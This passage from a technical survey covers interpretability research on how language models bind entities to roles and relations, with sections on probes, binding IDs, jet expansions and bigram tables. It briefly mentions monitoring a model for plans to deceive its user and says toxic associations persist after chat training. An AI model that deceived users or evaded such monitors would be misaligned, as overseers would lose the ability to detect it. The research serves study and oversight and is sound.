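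These results don't quite establish that the models use tensor products. In the replacement experiment, fillers had 128 coordinates and roles had four, while the sentences used only 82 words in three roles. With that many coordinates, $W$ can map each word-role pair to any vector, independently of the other pairs. The approximation could therefore fit a model in which "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" had unrelated vectors. A good fit shows that the hidden state is roughly a sum of one vector for each word in its role, but a tensor product also requires those vectors to be built from shared fillers and roles.

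A better test uses pairings left out of the fit, and Zhang and McCoy report that the approximation extended to these in an exploratory experiment. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* finds similar evidence in a network trained on the board game Othello, where probes for the colour of the piece on each square factor into vectors for squares, vectors for colours and a matrix that combines them. In both cases, though, the researchers knew the roles in advance, and Zhang and McCoy's sentences all had the same form.

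In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) described an action between two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, in several grammatical constructions, and tested whether a linear probe could tell which person acted. At the end of the sentence, the probe was right 98% to 99% of the time in three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. But when they trained it on some pairs of people and tested it on another pair, it was right only 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

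This looks like bad news for a shared representation of roles, but a tensor product predicts much of it. Swapping the doctor and the nurse changes $T$ by

$$(f_{\text{doctor}} - f_{\text{nurse}})(r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}})^\top$$

up to a sign, where the agent acts and the patient is acted on. The direction depends on the two people as well as the two roles, so a linear probe fitted to doctors and nurses needn't work for drivers and passengers. We would expect it to be right about half the time, and Dawlah and colleagues attribute the score below that to the way they set up the probe. A network that stored each pair separately could also produce this failure, so it doesn't favour either account.

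Dawlah and colleagues were mainly concerned with tools that translate hidden states into lists of words. One such tool uses a small part of the hidden state, and that part identified the agent only 57% to 59% of the time, even for familiar pairs. Someone monitoring a model with such a list might not be able to tell whether the model is planning to deceive its user or the user is planning to deceive the model.

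### Tags for words that belong together

A transformer has a vector for every position, so it doesn't have to fit the whole sentence into one vector. It could mark "Lina" and "red" with one tag and "Niko" and "blue" with another. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in LLaMA-30b and call them binding IDs. In their main task, a text says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. To answer, it must combine a pairing it has just read with a capital it learned in training.

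Their hypothesis is that the hidden state for country $a$ in pair number $k$ is a sum,

$$h(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

and similarly for people. The difference $b(1) - b(0)$ between the two tags can then be estimated by averaging over many texts, since the countries average out. Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the first country's states and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange their tags and leave the countries themselves alone.

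| Edit | Right about the first person | Right about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

The row for both exchanges is especially good evidence because the second exchange undoes the first, whereas an edit that only damaged the hidden states would do more damage when applied twice.

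Adding a tag to each word's vector preserves the pairing only because the vectors stay at separate positions. If the model summed them, red with tag 0 plus blue with tag 1 would equal blue with tag 0 plus red with tag 1, and the pairing would be lost. Binding IDs therefore need several vectors to preserve the pairing, whereas tensor products preserve it within a single vector.

The tags are also fairly general. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from the same task or from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes and only 47% with tags from short biographies, compared with 33% by chance. Exchanging tags had the expected effect in most of the tasks they tried with LLaMA-30b, and in the main task it worked more reliably in larger models. But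 in one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism.

A tag seems to record roughly which pair came first, second or third. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information attached to the hidden states, the answers hardly changed, which suggests that the tags don't depend on a word's exact location. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists in nine models and found that order is a reliable cue at the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models also rely on the identity of the partner word and on more direct pointers to the answer.

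Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to extract whole statements. Some probes pick out names, and others pick out attributes such as occupations. The method then matches names to attributes by comparing them within a binding subspace, a set of directions in which words that belong together are similar. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." it should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist), not the crossed pairs.

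These probes were trained on simple English templates, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The statements they extracted matched the text in three situations where the model's answers didn't, including when the prompt contained malicious instructions and when gender bias affected the answer. A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model failed to bind the words correctly.

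The method can find only the kinds of statement that researchers have built probes for, a limitation that *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence (2025)* emphasises. It also gets the relation largely from the type of word. If a name shares a tag with a country, the method can report that the person lives there, but the tag wouldn't distinguish living in Italy from having been born there. To distinguish them, the model needs to bind an attribute to an entity and a relation jointly.

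### A grid of entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each entity has several relations. In one, a table was manufactured in Australia and designed in Italy, while a brush was designed in France and made in China. They number the entities and relations in the order in which the text introduces them:

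| | Relation 1: manufactured in | Relation 2: designed in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: table | Australia | Italy |
| Entity 2: brush | China | France |

The text mentions France before China, so the relation number isn't simply a country's place in the sentence.

Dai and colleagues took the hidden states of the attribute words, here the countries, at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct. They used partial least squares, a form of regression, to find a few directions in these states that vary closely with the two numbers. Two to five directions were enough for a near-perfect fit. Plotted along the top two, the words formed a grid, with entities separated along one direction and relations along the other. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B.

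In a shorter version of the paper, Dai and colleagues report that the directions still accounted for about 80% of the variation in the numbers when they reordered or removed attributes in the texts. When they fitted the directions on one subject area, such as cities, and tested them on another, such as jobs, the figure was usually between 45% and 80%, so the grid depends partly on the subject.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use this grid by moving the hidden state of an attribute word around it. The model gave the word its highest score when the state lay in the cell for the entity and relation in the question. Disturbing the states along the grid's directions made answers much less accurate, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

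They also changed the relation without changing the entity. One prompt gives "table to Australia" as an example and asks for the match for the brush. The example implies the relation *manufactured in*, so the answer is China. Shifting the state for "Australia" from that relation towards a second one, which links the brush to France, should change the answer to France. Across five subject areas, such edits raised the score of the expected new answer and lowered that of the original.

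Dai and colleagues used these indirect questions because a model could answer a direct one by matching the question's words to the text. The test therefore doesn't show how much the model relies on the grid to answer ordinary questions.

The numbering also means that a relation's coordinates would depend partly on the text. If another text mentioned design before manufacture, *designed in* would be relation 1. Relations with similar meanings did lie close together on the grid, so it doesn't record order alone. Still, this is a different kind of structure from a fixed map that sends every country to its capital.

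### Distance and direction

In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) propose a code in which relations do have fixed directions. They fit a matrix $B$ and compare each pair of entities through the difference

$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j)$$

The length of $\delta_{ij}$ should increase with the number of steps between the two entities in the graph of relations, and its direction should show which relation connects them. The probe learns a vector $p_r$ for each relation $r$, and the cosine between $\delta_{ij}$ and $p_r$ should be 1 if the relation holds from $i$ to $j$ and −1 if it holds from $j$ to $i$. For example, with objects on a grid, *left of* could be a shift along one axis and *above* a shift along the other. This is close to the translation model of Bordes and colleagues, but here the researchers look for this structure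 in a network that nobody designed to have it.

They tested five kinds of structure: the order of variables by size, objects in space, interactions between people, family trees and metro maps. Each training graph had 20 descriptions with the facts in random order. Related entities still tend to appear near each other in such texts, so each prompt ended with a list of all the entities in a fixed order, and the probe used the hidden states from that list.

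In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probe worked best at roughly layers 12 to 15, where the rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.80 for distance and between 0.50 and 0.70 for relation type. In an untrained copy of the network, both correlations were near zero. The probe also worked, though less well, with new names and new wordings. Scores fell as the graphs grew. For metro maps and interactions between people, adding two entities more than halved the score for relation type.

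Family trees show why a code like this can't be exact. Shifts give the same result in either order, so a person's mother's father would be at the same point as their father's mother. Diego-Simón and colleagues didn't assign a direction to the sibling relation, because one person's siblings are also siblings of each other, which no single direction can represent. The probe identified family relations relatively well even in early layers, probably because first names indicate gender.

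The model tended to give the correct answer a lower score when the probe's errors were larger. Diego-Simón and colleagues also report that adding a relation's direction to the hidden state of the correct answer shifted the model's predictions, though a direction can influence an answer without always shifting it the same way.

### A shared direction with changing effects

Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, studied this problem using sentences like the one about Lina and Niko. There are two possible colours for each person and two people to ask about, which makes eight prompts. If $a$ and $b$ are the two people's colours, coded as 1 or −1, and $q$ is the person in the question, also coded as 1 or −1, the hidden state at the question can be written exactly as

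$$h = \mu + aA + bB + qQ + ab\,I_{AB} + aq\,I_{AQ} + bq\,I_{BQ} + abq\,I_{ABQ}$$

Shu focused on the two terms containing both colours, $I_{AB}$ and $I_{ABQ}$. In three small models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, $I_{AB}$ made up 82% to 94% of the two terms' combined squared size. $I_{AB}$ is the same whoever the question is about. A single direction fitted on some names captured 80% to 89% of the term for new names.

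Shu calls this a relational background. The product $ab$ is 1 when the two colours match and −1 when they differ, so it represents a relation between the colours themselves. Swapping Lina's and Niko's colours doesn't change the product, so it doesn't represent which colour is bound to which person.

The same term remained when the text gave each person both a colour and a shape but the question was about shapes. In GPT-2, for instance, the interaction between colours was about as strong as when the question was about colours. Models therefore keep some information about what they have read even when the question doesn't require it.

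A direction like this can affect the choice of answer only indirectly. If we add a small multiple $\epsilon v$ of it to the hidden state in all eight prompts, the gap between the two colours' scores changes by about $\epsilon\, g^\top v$, where $g$ is the gap's sensitivity to the hidden state in that prompt. If $g$ were the same in every prompt, the edit would favour one colour equally throughout, and the answer wouldn't follow the person in the question any more or less closely than before. The edit can therefore affect the choice only if $g$ varies with the colours and the question.

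Shu found that adding the same vector at the same strength helped Qwen2.5 follow the question in one type of prompt but hindered it in another with different answer words. The average effect was positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama-3.2. In Llama, routes that passed only through later attention heads worked against the right choice, while routes that also passed through feed-forward blocks partly offset them. So we can't assume that a direction shared across names and questions has one fixed function.

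### What happens when the facts change

In the experiments so far, the facts about each entity stay the same throughout the text. Lina, for example, is red from beginning to end. In real texts, people and objects move around, and a model that kept an up-to-date record would have to revise its bindings as it read. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) presents evidence of such a record in two transformers, BART and T5. Linear probes could recover the current properties and relations of entities as a situation developed.

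In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about next-token models. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They fitted linear probes to the hidden state at the final "the". The table gives results for CodeLlama-13B, counting only objects that the text mentions.

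| What the probe has to predict | Accuracy at best | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box, if any, holds an object | below 30% | about 12% |
| Whether an object is in the box in question | near 90% | about 50% |

The model represents the contents of the box it needs, but apparently doesn't keep a complete record of all seven. Tang and colleagues also looked for intermediate results. If the model applied the changes one at a time, earlier contents of the box should be easiest to decode in earlier layers, and they weren't. They also couldn't decode a box's contents from the model's representation of the sentence that had just changed them. They conclude that the model collects the relevant facts from the text in parallel, and only after the question appears.

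This is compatible with the evidence for binding, because the two sets of experiments examine different positions. Feng and Steinhardt, and Dai and colleagues, edited hidden states at the words that state the facts. Those words can carry tags or grid coordinates even if no single position holds all the pairings. Once a question names an entity, attention can find the word with the matching tag. Tang and colleagues' analysis of added objects fits this account. Some attention heads pass on an object's place in the order of the text, and later heads use this to retrieve the object.

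Changes are harder because a next-token model can't revise what it has already computed. If a text says "the apple is in Box 0" and later moves the apple to Box 1, the hidden states at the first "apple" stay the same. The model can only add information at later positions and separate old facts from new ones when it answers. In the encoders of BART and T5, every position can also use the text that comes after it, which may explain why Li, Nye and Andreas could find the current state at the words themselves.

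The polar probe uses a separate hidden state for each entity, taken from a list of names that follows the full description. By then the model has read every fact, so when it processes each name again, it can gather the facts about that entity much as it would to answer a question. The probe can therefore succeed even if the model didn't keep a running record of the graph while reading the description.

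Some results involve several facts at one position. Zhang and McCoy recovered a subject, verb and object from the representation at a full stop, and Shu found information about two people's colours at the question. But these structures are much smaller than seven boxes with changing contents. A single hidden state may be able to hold only a few bindings, which would fit the decline in the polar probe's scores on larger graphs. Running the same probes on texts with two, four and seven boxes, with and without changes, would help separate the effects of size and updating.

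Collecting facts only at the end can also cause errors. Tang and colleagues found that the models handle "Remove the jar from Box 2" by attaching a tag to the object that suppresses it in the answer, whichever box the question is about. If Box 1 also contains a jar, the tag could wrongly remove it from the answer about Box 1. They used this mechanism to predict several kinds of error, confirmed that the models make them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

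## Can the computation be rewritten so that its stored associations become visible?

Probes and interventions start from a list of examples, so they can reveal only the relations that someone thought to test. But whatever a model learned in training has to be somewhere in its weights. We could look for it there directly if we could write the network's computation as a sum of parts simple enough to list. For a network made only of matrices, the computation can be written exactly as such a sum.

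### A linear network as a sum of tables

Suppose each block multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds the result to what was there. With an embedding matrix $E$, an unembedding matrix $U$ and two blocks, the network computes

$$U(I + A_2)(I + A_1)E = UE + UA_1E + UA_2E + UA_2A_1E$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. Each term on the right is a path that passes through some blocks and skips the rest. A network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ paths of the form $U W_S E$, where $W_S$ is the product of the matrices that the path uses.

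Each path is a table with one entry for each pair of input and output tokens. Each entry is a bilinear score of the same form that Nickel and colleagues used for triples. *Uncovering Interpretable Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, another chapter of Yihong Chen's thesis, likens $W_S$ to the matrix for a relation.

For an example, take a vocabulary of three words, "France", "Paris" and "French", and the blocks

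$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the embedding of "France" be (1, 0), and let the rows of $U$ be (−1, 0) for "France", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 0) for "French". Each path has a 3 × 3 table, and these are the scores for the next word when the input is "France":

| Path | Vector before unembedding | France | Paris | French |
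|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips both blocks | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block 1 only | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Block 2 only | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Block 1, then block 2 | (2, 0) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole network | (3, 0) | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The four paths add up exactly to the whole network, but an association in one path's table may not hold in the model, because another path can cancel it. For example, the path through block 1 links "France" to "Paris", and the path through block 2 cancels that link.

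A linear network also differs from a knowledge graph model, which has one matrix per relation and uses the question to determine which matrix to apply. The linear network applies all its paths to every input and adds the results, so it gives "France" and "Paris" the same score whether the question is about France's capital or its language. Selecting a relation requires some part of the computation to change with the context.

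### Paths through attention

In a transformer, attention can supply that. Elhage and colleagues introduced path expansion for small transformers that have attention but no feed-forward blocks. If we run such a model once, record how much each position attends to every other, and hold those weights fixed, the scores become a linear function of the tokens. (This leaves out normalisation.)

The direct path, $UE$, moves no information between positions, so it can record only which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A path through one attention head relates an earlier token, the current token and the next token. Elhage and colleagues call these three tokens a skip-trigram because other tokens can come between the first two.

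A skip-trigram can look just like a triple. In "France, with its capital Paris", the three tokens would be "France", "capital" and "Paris". But a head stores the combination as two separate tables. One determines how strongly "capital" attends to "France", and the other determines how much "France" then raises the score of "Paris". Roughly,

$$\text{effect} = f_1(\text{France}, \text{capital}) \times f_2(\text{France}, \text{Paris})$$

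Elhage and colleagues found that storing several associations in one attention head can cause errors. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Likewise, a head that promotes "Paris" after "France … capital" and "French" after "France … language" would also promote "French" after "France … capital". To distinguish the two relations, the model needs separate heads or a later step that corrects the error.

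Most of what these small models store is simpler than that. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copy, meaning they raise the score of the token they attend to.

### Why nonlinear blocks break the split

Feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, aren't linear. Many older models use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a ReLU receives 3 from one earlier block and −1 from another. Their sum is positive, so the ReLU returns 2. If we apply it to each input separately, we get 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The output depends on both inputs together, so we can't simply divide it between them.

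Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, deal with this by using Taylor expansions, which approximate a function from its value and derivatives at one point. The jet of order $k$ at a base point $x_0$ is the expansion up to the $k$-th derivative:

$$J^k f(x_0)(x) = f(x_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{j!}\, D^j f(x_0)\,(x - x_0)^{\otimes j}$$

For $k = 0$ it is just the constant $f(x_0)$, and for $k = 1$ it is a straight-line approximation.

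Now let a block $f$ receive a sum $\bar{x} = x_1 + \dots + x_N$, and choose weights $w_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1. Then $f(\bar{x})$ equals the weighted average of $N$ copies of itself. Chen and colleagues approximate each copy from a different base point, one for each part of the sum:

$$f(\bar{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, J^k f(x_i)(\bar{x}) + O(r^{k+1}), \qquad r = \max_i w_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert$$

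The last term means that the error shrinks at least as fast as $r^{k+1}$ as $r$ approaches zero. In a real network, though, $r$ depends on how far each block's output is from the sum of all the blocks' outputs, and this distance need not be small.

### What the expansion gains and loses

For the ReLU with inputs 3 and −1, the zeroth-order expansion gives $3w_1 + 0w_2 = 3w_1$. This equals the correct output, 2, only if $w_1 = 2/3$. If the inputs are 3 and −2, the correct output is 1, so $w_1$ must be 1/3. If they are 3 and 1, no weights give the correct output, because it is 4 and a weighted average of 3 and 1 can't exceed 3.

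The first-order expansion can be exact. When the inputs 3 and −1 are summed, the ReLU receives 2. Around 3 the ReLU has slope 1, so the approximation at 2 is $3 + (2 - 3) = 2$. Around −1 both the value and the slope are zero, so the approximation is 0. Setting $w_1 = 1$ therefore gives the correct output, 2. Chen and colleagues prove that for almost every input some choice of weights makes the expansion exact, and that residual networks with only ReLU nonlinearities have an exact first-order expansion. But the right weights depend on the inputs. If the inputs are 3 and −5, the two approximations are −2 and 0 and the correct output is 0, so we need $w_1 = 0$. Choosing the right weight requires knowing whether the sum is positive.

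First-order terms also gain accuracy by mixing the inputs. The term based at 3 is correct because it includes the other input, −1. The mixing is clearest for a linear block, whose first-order expansion is the block itself at any base point. Each of the $N$ terms then equals $w_i A\bar{x}$, a scaled copy of the whole output. An earlier version of the work, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024), notes that one must reorganise the terms to recover the separate paths of the linear case. Zeroth-order terms keep the inputs apart but are much less accurate.

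### Expanding a whole network

With two nonlinear blocks, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the second block receives $x_0 + x_1$, where $x_0$ is the embedding and $x_1 = \gamma_1(x_0)$. At order zero, its output becomes

$$\gamma_2(x_0 + x_1) \approx w_0\,\gamma_2(x_0) + w_1\,\gamma_2(x_1)$$

There are now four vectors, one for each path in the linear example. The decoder (the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix) is also nonlinear, so the algorithm expands it around each one. In a deeper network, the terms from one block become the base points for the next, giving up to $2^L$ paths for $L$ blocks. OLMo-7B has 32 layers with two blocks each, which would give about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ paths, so researchers have to choose a few.

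The algorithm then subtracts the chosen paths from the model's actual output and records the difference as the remainder $\delta$:

$$\text{output} = \sum \text{paths} + \delta$$

This equation holds for any paths and weights, even useless ones, because $\delta$ is defined as whatever they leave out. The smaller $\delta$ is, the more of the model's behaviour the paths capture.

Raising the order of the expansion doesn't reliably reduce its error, as Chen and colleagues say in both versions. One reason is that Taylor expansions can fail far from their base point. For example, the logistic function, $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which is part of the feed-forward blocks in many current models, equals 0.98 at 4. Expansions around 0 of order 1, 3, 5 and 7 give 1.50, 0.17, 2.30 and −1.15, so the error grows with the order. Chen and colleagues therefore present their expansions as ways to rewrite the computation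 so that it is easier to interpret, rather than as approximations with guaranteed accuracy.

### The logit lens as a special case

The logit lens is a popular way of seeing what a model would predict partway through its computation. An online author known as nostalgebraist proposed it, and it applies the decoder to the hidden state after a middle layer as if that layer were the last. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after block $\ell$ and $h_L$ is the final one, then

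$$J^0\,\text{Dec}(h_\ell)(h_L) = \text{Dec}(h_\ell)$$

The left side is the decoder's zeroth-order jet, and the right side is the logit lens. The remainder, $\text{Dec}(h_L) - \text{Dec}(h_\ell)$, is the whole effect of the later blocks on the scores.

Chen and colleagues extend the lens in two ways. Their iterative lens keeps $h_\ell$ as the base point but uses a higher-order expansion. Their joint lens expands the decoder around the output of every block to show what each block contributes.

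The iterative lens seems to help with GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the ordinary logit lens works badly. For the text "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer", the logit lens after block 1 returns "Supporters" at all eight positions, while the first-order iterative lens matches the model's final prediction at five of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher orders capture the indirect effects of early blocks on the output.

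There is a less interesting explanation, though. The first-order lens is

$$J^1\,\text{Dec}(h_1)(h_L) = \text{Dec}(h_1) + D\,\text{Dec}(h_1)\,(h_L - h_1)$$

and this includes $h_L$, the final hidden state. The correct predictions could therefore come from later blocks even if block 1 contributed nothing to them.

To estimate the size of the remainder, Chen and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the expansion's scores and the model's. For the lenses, the average similarity over 100 sentences was usually between 0.85 and 1. But a high similarity doesn't guarantee the same predictions. In one example with GPT-2, the first-order joint lens had a similarity that rounded to 1.000, yet its top token matched the model's at only one of eight positions.

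This can happen because adding the same number to every token's score can change the cosine similarity but leaves the probabilities the same. For example, adding 100 to each score turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (101, 100) and (100, 101), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.99995, even though the two still favour different tokens. Comparing the probabilities, or just the top tokens, would be a more useful test.

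### Reading tables without any text

The lenses explain one text at a time. Chen and colleagues get tables that cover every input by choosing paths short enough to evaluate on the entire vocabulary.

A path that avoids attention receives no information from other positions, so its output depends only on the current token. The path through one feed-forward block can be read by taking the embedding of every token, normalising it, passing it through that block, normalising the result and multiplying by the unembedding matrix. A softmax then gives a complete table of two-token sequences, called jet bigrams. This needs no text or further training, and it has been run on ordinary processors with a terabyte of memory.

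Adding one attention head gives a table of skip-trigrams. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would have $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ entries, so the procedure in Chen's thesis keeps only values above a threshold. The procedure also calculates attention as if the text contained every token in the vocabulary, whereas a running model compares only the tokens in the text.

The bigram tables have a similar problem. They all use zeroth-order jets based at the token's embedding, so the table for block 17 records what the block would do with that embedding alone. In a running model, the block normally never gets that input, because earlier blocks have added to the embedding.

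Chen and colleagues accept that the remainders for these tables can be large, since predicting a word from only the previous one is a small part of what the model does. They argue that a path can still be meaningful if it isolates a coherent part of the computation. That is reasonable, but it means that the high similarities reported for the lenses don't support the tables. Evidence that a table describes something the model uses has to come from removing the component.

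### What the tables contain

Several feed-forward blocks in OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B have tables dominated by one or two kinds of continuation. Chen and colleagues removed each of these blocks and measured how the continuation's score before softmax changed.

| Model | Feed-forward block | Continuation | Change in score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1 | "-ly" | −4.19 |
| OLMo-7B | 1 | "else" | −3.35 |
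| OLMo-7B | 3 | "-ing" | −0.58 |
| OLMo-7B | 9 | "'t", as in "can't" | −9.73 |
| OLMo-7B | 17 | "than" | −4.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 19 | "-s" | −7.42 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | "-ing" | −14.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 | "-es" | −3.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | "-ing" | −9.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | "-ity" | −11.93 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | "-ly" | −9.14 |

Most of these effects are large. Lowering a token's score by 4.19 would divide its odds by about 66 if nothing else changed. Two blocks in Llama-2-7B promote "-ing", and some blocks promote several endings, so blocks and functions don't match one to one.

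The results for attention heads are much weaker. Chen and colleagues used skip-trigrams to identify the roles of four heads in OLMo-7B's first attention block.

| Head | Apparent role | Example | Change in score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mathematical text | "Lemma … let s" | −0.1570 |
| 26 | Dates | "20 … 23-" | −0.0093 |
| 16 | "for … purposes" | "for … use purposes" | −0.0019 |
| 30 | "into account …" | "into … account possible" | −0.0001 |

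Removing head 2 lowers the odds of the continuation by about 15%, but removing head 30 lowers them by only 0.01%. The score fell in all four cases, as predicted from the tables, but an effect as small as head 30's makes no practical difference to the output. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may do the same job, so removing any one of them has little effect. They also note that they examined only some of each head's paths. Either explanation could be right, but the result would be the same if the head had almost no role in producing the phrase.

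Even the large effects of feed-forward blocks are hard to interpret without controls. The reported changes are only for the continuation selected in the table. If removing block 6 lowered the score of every token by 14.61, the probabilities would stay the same. To show that the block has a special role in predicting "-ing", we would need to measure how removing it affects other endings and how removing other blocks affects "-ing". Elhelo and Geva made such comparisons for attention heads.

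### How the tables change during training

The direct path is easy to follow through training because it uses only the embedding matrix, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. Chen and colleagues extracted the top bigrams from saved versions of OLMo-7B over 555,000 training steps, or about 2.5 trillion tokens. At the start, the top bigrams were nonsense such as "ICUirling". The table shows how some later entries ranked, with a dash where the pair wasn't in the top ten.

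| Pair | 100,000 steps | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 555,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "at least" | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 8th |
| "its own" | 3rd | 5th | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |
| "&" then "amp" (a web code) | – | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| "make sure" | – | – | 10th | 9th | 5th |
| "VENT thanks" | 5th | – | – | – | – |

The scores of word pairs evidently change in different ways during training. "Amp" almost always follows "&" in web code, and this pair's score rose to the top and stayed there. "Make" and "sure" each occur with many other words, and their score was still rising when training ended. The score of "at least" rose early and later fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that it fell because the model learned more of the other words that can follow "at".

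The fall could also mean that another part of the network took over the association. Elhage and colleagues observed that the direct path tends to supply the word statistics that other paths don't. If a feed-forward block began to promote "least" after "at", the link in the direct path could weaken while the model's predictions stayed the same. A change in one table therefore doesn't show by itself that the model as a whole has gained or lost an association.

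Chen and colleagues also measured what share of the final top 1,000 bigrams were already in the top 1,000 at each step. This share kept rising long after step 50,000, although the training loss was hardly improving. They take this as a sign that the model was still learning useful pairs. But the share has to reach 100% at the last step, because the table is compared with its own final state, so it would also rise if the table were merely drifting.

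Their other measure is better because it is based on real text. It adds up the probabilities that the direct path gives to the 1,000 most common bigrams in that text, weighted by how often the first token occurs. This total also rose overall, which is evidence that the table came to resemble the training data. It dipped twice, and Chen's thesis suggests several possible reasons but doesn't test them.

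### Comparing models by their tables

If two models have the same vocabulary, we can compare their tables entry by entry. Llama-2-7B's top bigram is "more than". CodeLlama-Python-7B, a version trained further on code, has pairs such as "**kwargs", which is common in Python, among its top 1,000. We can thus use the tables to infer what kind of text a model has learned from, without designing a test for it.

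A comparison of toxic word pairs is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues added up the bigram probabilities for a list of toxic pairs in Llama-2-7B before and after the training that turned it into a chat model.

| Measure of toxicity | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, a standard benchmark | 21.25 | 0 |
| Toxic bigrams in the tables | 0.03445 | 0.03377 |
| Toxic replies, no added provocation | 38% | 23% |
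| Toxic replies, strong provocation | 88% | 84% |

The benchmark score fell to zero, but the total for toxic bigrams fell by only 2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training hid the toxic associations without removing them. The replies under strong provocation support this conclusion, but the bigram total alone does not, because declining a toxic request depends on the whole prompt and the tables leave out everything that depends on more than one token. The tables would hardly change even if chat training had greatly changed how the model responds to context.

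### How far token pairs are from triples

Chen acknowledges in the thesis that the tables contain fragments of language, not meaningful entities or relations, and leaves factual structure for later work. Choosing different examples would not be enough to fill this gap.

Many entities have names that span several tokens. For "Miles Davis", a path without attention takes only "Davis" (or a piece of it) as input, so its table has the same row for everyone with that surname. A path through one head can combine two tokens, but a name like "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" requires combining more. In the usual account of recall, early layers combine the tokens at the name's last token, and these paths leave out most of that computation.

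The tables also predict only the next token, and "France" is rarely followed directly by "Paris". Ravfogel and colleagues had the same difficulty with people's names. Ranking pairs by probability makes this worse because it favours fixed expressions over facts, so a model could store every country's capital and still have none of them among its top 1,000 bigrams.

The pairs also aren't labelled by relation. "&amp", "make sure" and "its own" all come from the direct path, and nothing marks them as different kinds of link. Chen and colleagues classify pairs as one-to-one or many-to-many, as researchers do with relations in knowledge graphs, but here the terms describe only how well two neighbouring tokens predict each other.

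Finally, some of what a model does with context isn't a stored association. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, even though its pairs are new and couldn't be in a table of learned pairs. This ability depends on one head changing where another attends, which path expansion with fixed attention weights takes as given.

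Tables can still help us study relations. We could choose a path, give it the names of many countries and check whether it ranks each country's capital highly but not its language. If it does, the path might be a shared operation, and we could remove it to see whether the model can no longer recall capitals but can still recall languages. However, this needs a list of known facts, which the approach was meant to avoid.

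### An exact rewriting for one input

The remainder disappears if we give up on having one table for every input. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses the fact that each operation in many current transformers has the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ itself depends on the input. After running the model on a text, we can freeze every such matrix at the value it had. The rest of the computation is then linear, and the final hidden state is

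$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i$$

with one matrix $J_i$ for each input token's embedding $x_i$. In tests with Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$, which is close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

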